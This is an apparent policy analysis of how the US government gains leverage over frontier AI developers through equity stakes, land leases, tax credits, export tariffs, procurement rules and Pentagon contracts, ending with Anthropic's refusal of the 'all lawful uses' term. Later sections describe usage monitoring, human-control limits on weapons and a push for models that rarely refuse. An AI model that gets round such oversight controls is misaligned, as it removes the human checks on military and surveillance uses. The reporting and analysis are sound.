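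Shares have one advantage over a profit tax, which is that a shareholder gains as soon as the company's value rises. A company that loses money for years owes little profit tax, even while its owners become enormously rich because investors expect profits later. But Altman's 5% would give the public only a small part of that gain, and it is far too low if the public's share is supposed to replace lost wages.

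The usual reason for a government to invest in a company is weak for the leading American AI developers. Jonathan Hillman, who built the Council on Foreign Relations' list of government stakes, looks for an industry that matters strategically and cannot attract enough private money. AI clearly matters strategically, but OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single funding round. Canada's finance minister defends the government's $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, a Toronto AI developer, as helping a national company reach global scale, according to BetaKit's *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child” for government investment*. The largest American developers already have that scale.

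### A shareholder that also regulates

Suppose officials are deciding whether to delay an OpenAI model because it might help criminals hack computer systems, and a delay would reduce the company's value by 10%. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a public fund that owned 5% of the company would lose $6.25 billion, and one that owned 50% would lose $62.5 billion. The officials might still order the delay, but they would have to explain the loss to everyone expecting a payment from the fund.

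The federal government already gains when companies do well, because it taxes their profits at 21%, so the conflict of interest is less new than critics suggest. But tax revenue comes from the whole economy, and no official is responsible for how much one company contributes. A fund with a few large holdings would publish their value, and its managers would be accountable if that value fell.

Separating the fund from the regulators would help. The directors of Sanders's commission would be independent of the Commerce Department, which tests models and controls exports. Lutnick, by contrast, was running the export controls on Anthropic's newest models in June while arguing for a fund to hold AI companies' shares. Sanders's commission would also have to promote public safety, worker welfare, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, and its directors could put those goals ahead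 of profit.

Bessent's accounts would keep the shares further from the regulators, but parents who could see AI shares in their children's accounts would have a reason to oppose any rule that lowered the share price.

### Rescues

Senator Elizabeth Warren warned White House officials in November 2025 against bailing out OpenAI or its competitors. According to Quartz, she is concerned that a government with shares in an AI company would have a strong incentive to rescue it if it got into trouble, and to be lenient about safety rules in the meantime.

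Protecting a $62.5 billion stake would be a poor reason for the government to rescue OpenAI and take on its spending commitments of more than $665 billion. The government would worry more about the banks, suppliers and data-centre builders that a collapse would hurt, and it would do so even if it owned no shares. It had no stake in AIG before it rescued the company in 2008.

A stake could still make a rescue more likely by changing what lenders expect. If they believed that the government would never let its own investment fail, they would lend to OpenAI at lower interest rates. OpenAI could then borrow more, and its failure would do more damage. Mallaby suspects that Altman wants this kind of signal of government backing before OpenAI sells shares to the public. Altman's stated reason is to give Americans a share of AI's gains.

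Sanders's bill forbids using the fund's money to save a failing company, but Congress could still vote for a rescue with other money. Sanders's office says the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if their value fell. Taxpayers would have paid nothing for the shares, but the fund would bear half of any fall in the companies' value, and its payments to the public would shrink.

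### Favouritism between rivals

If OpenAI were the only developer to give the government shares, officials would have a financial reason to favor it over Anthropic or Google when they award contracts or review new models. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that this would be like a referee having a personal stake in the teams.

The Intel deal gives some reason to take seriously the concern that the government would favor companies it partly owns. During the negotiations, Intel's finance chief was told that the board should consider the benefits of "having a friend in this administration", including help with customers, according to board papers quoted in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026). After the deal, Lutnick asked other technology leaders, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, to consider Intel when they needed chips, according to Mallaby's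 account of a New York Times report. If the government found customers for OpenAI in the same way, it would be taking them from OpenAI's American competitors.

Altman's plan partly answers this objection. The government would own the same percentage of every leading developer, so it would gain less from helping one of them beat another. But it would still have a reason to protect those companies from newer rivals outside the fund, and from price competition that reduced all their profits. Foreign customers might also distrust American AI. Quartz compares this to Washington's suspicion of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, over its ties to the Chinese state.

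Some investors doubt that OpenAI's offer was mainly about sharing wealth. One who owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that it looked like a political move to win the administration's favour. The timing is consistent with that view, since the 5% figure became public six days after OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6. But Altman had first suggested a stake more than a year earlier, so the delay cannot have prompted the idea, though it may explain why the talks picked up in the summer.

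### What Congress would have to do

Sanders's plan is a tax, so only Congress can enact it. A voluntary gift of shares from OpenAI would probably need legislation too, according to Axios and the Financial Times. The Commerce Department could argue that the CHIPS Act covered its Intel deal, though a court is now considering that argument. No similar law gives an agency money to invest in AI developers. The government would not need money to buy donated shares, but someone would still need legal authority to manage a permanent fund, and the Constitution requires Congress to approve any payments from the Treasury to the public.

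Congress has shown little enthusiasm. Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis called the idea of stakes in AI companies a "head-scratcher", according to Semafor. Critics of Sanders's bill told The Center Square that it would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. The bill is meant to prevent such moves by taxing many companies that shift their legal home overseas as if they were still American, but it could not stop researchers from starting new companies elsewhere.

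A House bill to renew the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies for national defence, would create a legal framework for the executive branch's share purchases. Rebecca Patterson, Mallaby's co-host, said it would also approve the purchases already made.

Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 elections, and DeHaven expects them to investigate the government's stakes when they take over in January. Some have already asked for documents about the mining deals. They want to know what prevents a shareholding from influencing permits and other regulatory decisions, and who bears the loss if an investment fails.

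## What do AI companies get from the government besides contracts?

Frontier AI companies also want land and electricity for data centres, lower taxes and tariffs, cheaper loans, and access to government laboratories. These can make a model cheaper to build and run. They can also make a company dependent, because a developer that has planned a data centre around a federal lease or a tax break has a reason not to annoy whoever can take it away. Officials gain more influence when they can choose more freely who benefits.

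### Land, power and permits

Electricity is harder to find than land. According to RAND's *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands*, almost none of the military and Energy Department sites it assessed could power a one-gigawatt data centre without major new infrastructure. (A gigawatt is enough for about 750,000 homes.) At that scale, the energy infrastructure costs about as much as the data centre.

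The Energy Department has a lot of discretion over who may build on its land. It identified 16 possible sites in April 2025 and later took four forward, according to MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project*. It invites proposals, picks a developer and then negotiates a lease, so a developer can win the competition and still not get the site. Projects can also depend on state regulators, who must approve the power agreement for a planned $100 billion campus in Paducah, Kentucky, according to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026). The investment firm developing that campus was still looking for tenants in July.

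OpenAI has the most to gain so far among the frontier AI companies. In March 2026 the department announced it was leasing land at a former uranium plant in Pike County, Ohio, to an affiliate of SoftBank's SB Energy. In August, OpenAI agreed to rent about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity on the campus for 20 years. OpenAI owns part of SB Energy, and Sam Altman was an early investor in it, according to PORTSfuture's *Nvidia backing $105 billion in financing for OpenAI data center* (2026), which relays a CNBC report.

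The government also helped with the campus's electricity supply. Under a trade agreement with the United States, Japan is to provide $33.3 billion for gas-fired power generation for the campus, according to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026). In return, SB Energy promised to pay for new transmission lines and a faster clean-up of the site. The promise to pay for transmission lines follows the administration's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Amazon, Google and other large technology companies agreed in that pledge to pay for the power and grid equipment their data centres need, according to MeriTalk's *DOE, Commerce Launch Public-Private Partnership for AI Data Center Energy Buildout*.

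It is not clear how much the federal land is worth to OpenAI, and the Japanese money may matter more than the lease. In its permit applications, SB Energy places several data centres on just over 1,000 acres of private land nearby, according to *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* (Forster, 2026). OpenAI (2026) described the project as covering both private and federal land, and thanked the Trump administration for its leadership in redeveloping the site.

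OpenAI has also asked for faster permits. In an October 2025 letter to the White House science office, its head of global affairs called for quicker environmental reviews and standard rules for connecting large electricity users to the grid (Lehane, 2025). Such rules would help OpenAI's competitors just as much and give officials less influence over any one company than a negotiated lease does.

### Tax credits and tariff exemptions

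The Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit is the tax break that OpenAI most clearly wanted for its own data centres. Congress created it in the CHIPS Act to encourage companies to build chip factories, and the Treasury Department writes the detailed rules. A company that meets the conditions in the law can claim the credit whether or not officials like the company.

Lehane asked the administration to work with Congress, which alone could change the credit, to extend it to AI data centres, AI servers and electrical equipment such as transformers. The credit is worth 35% of eligible spending, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). In the same letter, Lehane put the planned investment in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, at more than $400 billion over three years. If all of that spending qualified, the credit would be worth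 $140 billion, nearly 16 times what the government agreed to pay for its Intel shares. OpenAI would receive less than that, since some costs would probably not qualify and its partners would claim part of the money.

Developers benefit from a tariff exemption. In January 2026, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, but exempted chips for data centres in the United States. A developer that imports $1 billion of these chips for an American data centre avoids a $250 million tariff. Startups, researchers and government bodies have exemptions too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

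The exemption for data centres covers every developer, so it doesn't favour one over another. The Commerce Secretary has more discretion over uses that Trump's proclamation doesn't list. He can exempt them if he decides they strengthen the American technology supply chain, and he chooses which factors to consider.

### Loans and the "backstop" dispute

The government can also make borrowing cheaper by guaranteeing a loan, which means promising to repay the lender if the borrower can't. If a guarantee cut the interest rate on a $10 billion loan from 9% to 6%, the borrower would save $300 million a year. The government might pay very little if the company did well, but it could lose billions if the company failed.

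On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal conference that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". She soon wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments (Tangermann, *Trump Admin Says It’s Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*). David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, replied that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He said that if one company failed, others would take its place.

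Altman wrote on November 6 that "we do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters", according to Tom's Hardware. The next day, officials told Bloomberg that the administration was not considering a backstop (*Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

Lehane's letter, sent nine days before Friar spoke, is barely consistent with Altman's statement. Lehane asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers of products such as transformers and copper, not for OpenAI's data centres. He suggested funding this aid through the Energy Department's Loan Programs Office and the Defense Production Act. For data centres themselves he asked for the tax credit, which Altman called "super different than loan guarantees to OpenAI", according to Business Day (2025). Altman also said that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees with the government for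 building chip factories, according to Reuters.

Altman is right that a tax credit is different from a loan guarantee, because the government would not have to repay OpenAI's lenders if the company collapsed. But taxpayers would still cover up to 35% of the eligible cost of a data centre. Senator Warren warned the White House about both kinds of help in a November 2025 letter, available on the Senate Banking Committee website, which said OpenAI had asked for guarantees or grants that could prop up its investments in data centres. Her description goes further than Lehane's request, though cheaper transformers would also make OpenAI's data centres cheaper. In a second letter, published in January (Senator Warren's office, 2026), she accused OpenAI of "privatizing profits" while looking for ways to make the public pay if its strategy failed.

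OpenAI has not announced a federal guarantee for its data centres since then. For the Ohio campus, it got a private guarantee from Nvidia, which agreed to support up to $105 billion of financing and to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. Nvidia has a reason to take the risk because the campus will use only its AI chips. The arrangement makes OpenAI more dependent on Nvidia than on the government for financing.

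Federal lending to other parts of the industry has grown. The Export-Import Bank, a federal agency that helps foreign customers buy American goods, has committed billions of dollars to exports of American AI infrastructure, according to TNW's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*.

### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in scientific research. The Secretary of Energy runs it through the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a single AI platform that will draw on the government's huge collections of scientific data.

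The Energy Department chooses which companies to work with. Its early list of 24 organisations, published in *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, but not Meta. Anthropic described its agreement as a multi-year partnership that could affect work at all 17 of the department's laboratories.

So far, the frontier companies have announced more contributions to the programme than income from it. In October 2026, eleven companies promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026). Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Anthropic and Google also contributed. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, since the price of computing normally includes a profit.

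AI companies get access to scientists and difficult research problems, and the scientists get used to the companies' models. Some companies also get federal money. Large teams applying for a share of a $293 million research fund had to include a company, and companies outnumbered universities, laboratories and nonprofits in the first 278 team awards. A laboratory that designs its experiments around one company's model may later find it hard to switch, so the government can also become dependent on the company.

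### A share of chip sales to China

In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling chips such as Nvidia's H20 to China, in exchange for export licences. In December, Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 there if the government received 25%.

The 25% is a tariff on imports, which applies because the chips pass through the United States on their way to China. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and a January 2026 rule requires Nvidia to send them to the United States for testing by an independent laboratory before exporting them. Nvidia owes the tariff when the chips arrive, although American data centres are exempt from it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security then decides on export licences case by case. Sales to China also cannot exceed half the quantity Nvidia ships to American customers, according to Financial Express'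 *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper series, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. A 15% share of that revenue would be $360 million, and a 25% share would be $600 million. The payment may be lower because Nvidia did not say how many of the chips were H200s, and the 25% tariff applies to their value when they enter the United States. If Nvidia imported the chips at a value of $2 billion and sold them for $2.4 billion, it would owe $500 million.

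The original deal probably raised very little. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20 chips in one quarter of 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?*, and 15% of that is $7.5 million. One Wall Street firm had expected the deal to raise about $2 billion, according to the Tax Policy Center.

Nvidia stopped shipping Hopper chips to China in November 2026. It gave no reason, but The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the administration had tightened its export rules the day before the announcement. China had also restricted H200 imports, and about 600,000 of the chips were held in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland.

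### Is it an unlawful export tax?

The Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Critics argue that the 25% tariff is such a tax, because Nvidia would have no reason to bring China-bound chips into the United States if the government did not require it. In *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, Dong (2026) adds that the 2018 law on export controls forbids any fee in connection with a licence application. She quotes Trump saying he wanted Nvidia's chief executive to "pay us as a country something".

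The defence of the tariff is that Nvidia pays it when chips enter the country, not when they leave. The tariff might also apply to some chips that stay in the United States, and Nvidia could avoid it by making its chips for China in American factories. Trump imposed it under a trade law that lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court described that law as authorising tariffs.

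The critics seem to have the better argument. The exemptions are so broad that the tariff may apply only to chips on their way abroad, and the Supreme Court has said that how a tax works in practice matters more than its name. The ban on licence fees provides a more direct objection, but the Congressional Research Service found no court decisions interpreting it. The constitutional argument is weaker against the 2025 deal, because Nvidia could ship H20 chips to China without sending them through the United States.

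A court may never decide the question, because the government could refuse Nvidia's licences if the company sued and won. Two Nvidia shareholders went to court in January 2026, but they asked only to see company records. Dong thinks OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers could sue because the licences give their Chinese competitors more computing power. They would be suing the Commerce Department, which also tests their models.

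### Do benefits depend on a company's conduct or views?

Good evidence shows that officials attach conditions to benefits. Trump openly linked Nvidia's licences to payment, and SB Energy made commitments on power and clean-up as part of its land deal. These conditions concerned money and construction, not a company's opinions.

The clearest documented case of the government withdrawing something over a company's conduct involves Anthropic. On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology after a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic lost government business rather than benefits such as land or a tax break. The dispute did not permanently exclude it from federal research, since by October it was among the companies contributing to the Genesis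 Mission.

The evidence that the government has rewarded companies for friendliness is weaker. In the Straits Times article, Bloomberg's reporters see the H200 approval as a sign of the strong relationship between Trump and Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia at the time. That relationship may have helped, but Trump never approved the more advanced Blackwell chips that Nvidia wanted to sell to China. Huang had also argued publicly that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors, which gave Trump a policy reason to approve the H200 sales.

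OpenAI's Ohio lease also invites suspicion, because Altman had offered shares to the government and the company praised the administration when it announced the project. But no document or official's statement has shown that OpenAI's views influenced the choice of site or developer. SoftBank's role and the Japanese trade agreement explain the choice more simply.

Favouritism would be easier to hide in the Energy Department's choice of tenants and the Commerce Department's licences, which officials decide case by case, than in a tax credit that any qualifying company can claim. Even without favouritism, a company waiting for a lease or licence may decide not to criticise the government, and outsiders would have no way to know.

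## What can the government demand as a customer?

Leases and tax credits affect what a model costs to build. A purchase contract can also set requirements for how the model behaves, because the government can refuse to buy a model that doesn't meet them. Agencies already have the power to buy software, so they can add these requirements without a new statute. The requirements bind only companies that choose to sell to the government.

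Conditions the government sets on its own purchases may still affect a developer's other customers. Suppose an agency will buy a chatbot only if it gives shorter answers on political topics. The developer can add that requirement to the government's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything, and leave everyone else's version alone. But if the condition is about how the developer trains the model, meeting it for one customer means maintaining a second model, and the developer may find it cheaper to sell the changed model to everyone.

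### What agencies have bought

In June 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with OpenAI for prototype AI tools. A month later its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI with the same maximum. The Pentagon initially committed $1,999,998 to OpenAI, about 1% of the maximum, according to its contract notice.

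All four companies agreed to provide more than software, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), which draws on more than 400 pages of contract records that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. Each company promised to comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, forecast the risks of future models and join simulated exercises. In return, they could receive test data and briefings on military operations.

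Civilian agencies got their first AI tools almost free. In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA, 2025) announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency. As the early offers expired, GSA replaced OpenAI's with a 50% discount on usage for 27 months from October 2026, with no minimum spend. GSA estimates that its AI deals have saved $1.4 billion and expanded access for about 3.5 million federal employees. The savings come to about $400 per employee, and much of that is presumably revenue the companies gave up to get agencies to use their products.

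The Pentagon's 2026 deals put models on classified networks. OpenAI agreed to terms on February 27. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and a startup called Reflection. It did not disclose the financial terms (Noury, 2026, *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*). Oracle became the eighth company. In August, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's general AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

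### The order against "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, only if they meet two "Unbiased AI Principles". The order appears in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025).

The first principle, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids a model to manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) and forbids its developer to intentionally build in partisan judgments.

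One of Trump's complaints was about an image generator that had changed the race or sex of historical figures. But the order says the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". The administration could use purchasing to influence the content of AI answers without claiming a power to regulate them.

The neutrality principle is looser than the order's title suggests. A developer may build a judgment into a model if the user asks for it or can readily find out about it. Vendors can also comply by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or test results. A model with a noticeable political slant might therefore qualify if its developer disclosed the instructions behind the slant.

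### What a vendor must show

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into instructions for agencies on December 11, 2025. Under OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), an agency buying a language model must request at least:

- the acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may do with the model
- a model, system or data card, a document that summarises training, risks and test scores
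- guides or tutorials for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

Large developers already publish most of this. An agency can ask for more if it needs to, for instance because the public will use the chatbot. It might request the system prompt, a description of the content filters, or the results of bias tests. In one such test, the vendor asks the model paired questions on political topics and compares the answers. Agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

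Federal buyers can also ask whether the vendor changed the model to comply with rules from any government other than the federal one. That would include the European Union and, on a plain reading, California. A developer could then have to tell a federal buyer how it adapted its model to a state law the administration opposes.

If an agency finds a violation, the vendor gets time to correct it. A vendor that refuses can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model. OMB also told agencies to label the relevant requirements "material" to payment. *GSA's New AI Clause*, a law firm analysis on Mondaq, warns that this could expose vendors to the False Claims Act, under which a company that wrongly bills the government may owe three times the damages plus a penalty for each invoice.

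Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it. It does not bind national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to apply it to them. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticised OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for giving existing contracts little scrutiny. Agencies need to revise existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and must do so before extending them.

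### From guidance to a standard clause

GSA, which runs the catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts that many agencies buy from, went further than OMB. On March 6, 2026, it published *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a draft clause for all its contracts involving AI. Besides including the two principles, the draft gave the government a licence to use each AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It also barred systems from refusing requests because of a vendor's own policies.

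Companies objected, and GSA released a narrower draft in June. *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that GSA had pulled back from the broad licence. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections, including to the "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA issued its final text in late September, and FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* describes the main changes.

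| | March 2026 draft | Final clause, effective October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | AI sold to the government or used in doing the contracted work | Mainly language models the government buys |
| Political content | "Commercial efforts" to follow both principles | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Vendor's removal costs after termination | Reasonable costs, without a cap | At most 25% of the affected order |

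GSA kept a right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that officials could use the phrase to label certain content "ideological" and refuse to work with the vendor, as she told Will in *'Hallelujah'* (2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, thought the scaled-back clause still left some room for political abuse, but less than before.

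### Did any model change?

There is no clear public evidence that a developer retrained or altered a model because of the order. The rules didn't force many changes, since vendors could meet the minimum requirements with documents they mostly had and satisfy much of the neutrality principle through disclosure. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, told Will that GSA's revisions reflected how unworkable the requirement was, "both technically and contractually".

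The order could still influence models in ways that developers don't disclose. A developer that isn't sure what officials will count as ideological might make its model more cautious on race or gender, and would have little reason to say why. Outsiders could detect a shift by comparing versions of the model, but would struggle to tell how much of it came from the order and how much from ordinary commercial pressure to avoid offending customers.

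### The "all lawful uses" term

The Pentagon was more concerned with what its staff could do with a model. An "all lawful uses" term lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, whatever the developer's usage policy says. This reversed the earlier arrangement. When OpenAI won its first Pentagon award in June 2025, it said government users had to follow its policies, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*.

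The Pentagon held that a private contractor can't dictate how the military uses its tools. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that gaps in current law let the government, for example, conduct mass surveillance with data it buys commercially. Anthropic refused the term in February 2026, and OpenAI accepted it within hours of Anthropic losing its federal business.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes some of the contract's wording. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", with these written limits:

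- **Weapons.** The system will not direct autonomous weapons on its own wherever a law, a regulation or "Department policy" says that a person must be in control.
- **Other high-stakes decisions.** It will not take over decisions that require a person's approval under the same authorities.
- **Surveillance.** The Pentagon will not intentionally use it for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought commercially. The two sides added this on March 2, three days after the deal.

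The surveillance limit directly addresses Amodei's example, but it covers only "intentional" or "deliberate" monitoring. OpenAI added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use its services.

The weapons limit is weaker, because it applies only where some other rule already requires human control. OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen the limit. The published wording only partly supports this, because it includes a date for one Pentagon directive, on testing autonomous systems, but not for "Department policy". If the Pentagon dropped a requirement for human control, it and OpenAI could disagree about whether that requirement still applied under the contract.

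OpenAI relies more on technical controls. It provides the models only through the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and runs its own "safety stack", which includes programs that check for prohibited uses. OpenAI staff with security clearances also work alongside the military. These controls could stop a use that the contract's wording might allow. It is hard to judge how much power they give the company, because the government blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section of the contract document it released to The Intercept.

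OpenAI says its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called the agreement "80% safety theater" in a leaked memo, according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers.

### The other companies' limits

The Pentagon said the May agreements were for "lawful operational use". The Decoder presumes that the other seven companies accepted the same terms as OpenAI, but their contracts are not public. One company told reporters that its agreement required human oversight in certain situations (Altoona Mirror, 2026). Several have said that the military will not use their technology for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft,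 and Nvidia*. These statements bind the Pentagon only if the contracts contain similar wording.

The Intercept found no oversight section in the documents it received about Google and xAI. It was still waiting for the companies' classified-network contracts, so this is weak evidence that their contracts lack one.

Nvidia's agreement covers its Nemotron models, which are open, so the Pentagon can inspect and modify them. If the military ran such a model on its own computers, Nvidia could not watch for misuse the way OpenAI says it can with its own models, and any limit on how the military used it would depend almost entirely on the contract.

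### A model that rarely refuses

Even under an "all lawful uses" term, a model may decline a lawful request because its developer trained it to. The Pentagon wanted fewer such refusals. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document that called for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates".

OpenAI says this was an early draft and that the Pentagon removed the wording at its request. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and a separate document signed by both sides on February 6 indicates that OpenAI agreed to that version. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. It remains unclear whether OpenAI ever accepted the wording, but by OpenAI's own account, the Pentagon proposed it.

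GSA's March draft had a similar aim for civilian agencies. It barred refusals based on a vendor's policies but stated that vendors would not have to retrain their models. A vendor could remove filters or change the system prompt, but a model that had learned in training to refuse a request might still do so. The draft did not explain how the vendor could then comply.

### Is $200 million enough to matter?

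Anthropic reported $17 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, the full $200 million ceiling on its Pentagon award would equal about 26 hours of sales. Spread over two years, it would come to $100 million a year, or about 0.15% of annual revenue. When the Pentagon made the awards in mid-2025, Anthropic's revenue was about $1.4 billion a quarter, and an even quarterly share of the ceiling would still have added less than 2%.

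Actual payments may be much lower. In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, Poulson identified a $3.5 million contract as OpenAI's largest publicly recorded federal payout. The money alone therefore gives the Pentagon little leverage over a leading developer.

Access to government users is worth more to a developer than the contract revenue. Military users can give it problems and test data that it could not get elsewhere, and civil servants who learn its product may keep using it after a government discount ends. Approval for classified work also shows banks, hospitals and foreign governments that a demanding customer trusts the product. Removal for security reasons would have the opposite effect.

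Contractors can multiply the effect of a government decision. Claude reached classified users largely through Maven, a platform run by the defence contractor Palantir, so Anthropic's access to them depended partly on Palantir. GSA's final clause makes the main contractor responsible for compliance and requires "best efforts" to vet AI subcontractors. A contractor choosing between two similar models will probably pick the one less likely to cause trouble with its federal customers. It may use that model for commercial work too, to avoid running two.

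The Pentagon has eight companies on its classified networks, so it depends less on any one of them. A developer that refuses a condition now has to assume that a competitor will accept it.

### A buyer's choice or a rule for the industry?

Any customer may specify what it buys, and a company that dislikes the terms can sell to someone else. An agency that answers questions about benefits has good reason to want accurate, nonpartisan answers, and taxpayers should not have to fund a tool that fails to provide them. The military's case is stronger in one respect, because voters can remove the politicians who direct the armed forces but have no say over an AI company's usage policy.

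This argument works best for a single contract. GSA's March draft would have set terms for a large part of the industry, and existing sellers would have had 60 days to accept them or lose their place in the catalogue. The terms would also have affected some companies that had never dealt with the government. Mondaq gives the example of a 200-person firm that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The firm would have had to answer for its AI supplier's compliance, even though it buys the model on standard terms it cannot negotiate. The supplier would then have had to meet federal conditions or risk losing such customers.

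GSA first allowed two weeks for comments, then extended the period to four. In FedScoop's *GSA extends comments on sweeping AI clause after industry pushback*, Jennifer Aubel, a consultant with nearly 20 years' experience of GSA contracts, said she had never seen a change of this size introduced that way and would have expected formal rulemaking. In its comment letter, *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed making "any lawful use" the standard for every vendor.

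GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer and removed much of what companies had objected to, so its defenders can argue that the process worked roughly as rulemaking should. But GSA issued the final clause as a "class deviation", an exception to its own regulations that takes effect before formal rulemaking. It did not plan to publish a line-by-line account of its changes, so companies cannot easily tell which objections it accepted or why. Formal rulemaking is due to follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, but GSA has set no date.

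The Pentagon's terms had no public comment period. Secrecy is easier to justify for military operations than for a general rule about who decides how the government may use a model. The Constitution also limits contract conditions, particularly when officials use them to punish a company's speech.

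## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

Anthropic turned down the "all lawful uses" term in February 2026, and the Pentagon responded by excluding the company from defence work. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech. In September, an appeals court in Washington reviewed a separate order from the same week and ruled that the Pentagon had acted lawfully in a contract dispute. Both rulings stand, so Anthropic still can't supply the Pentagon despite its win in California.

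### The two uses Anthropic ruled out

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 and a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Military users had looser rules than ordinary customers and could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence. But the rules always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person making the decision.

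In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to the Pentagon's general AI portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction, and Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two.

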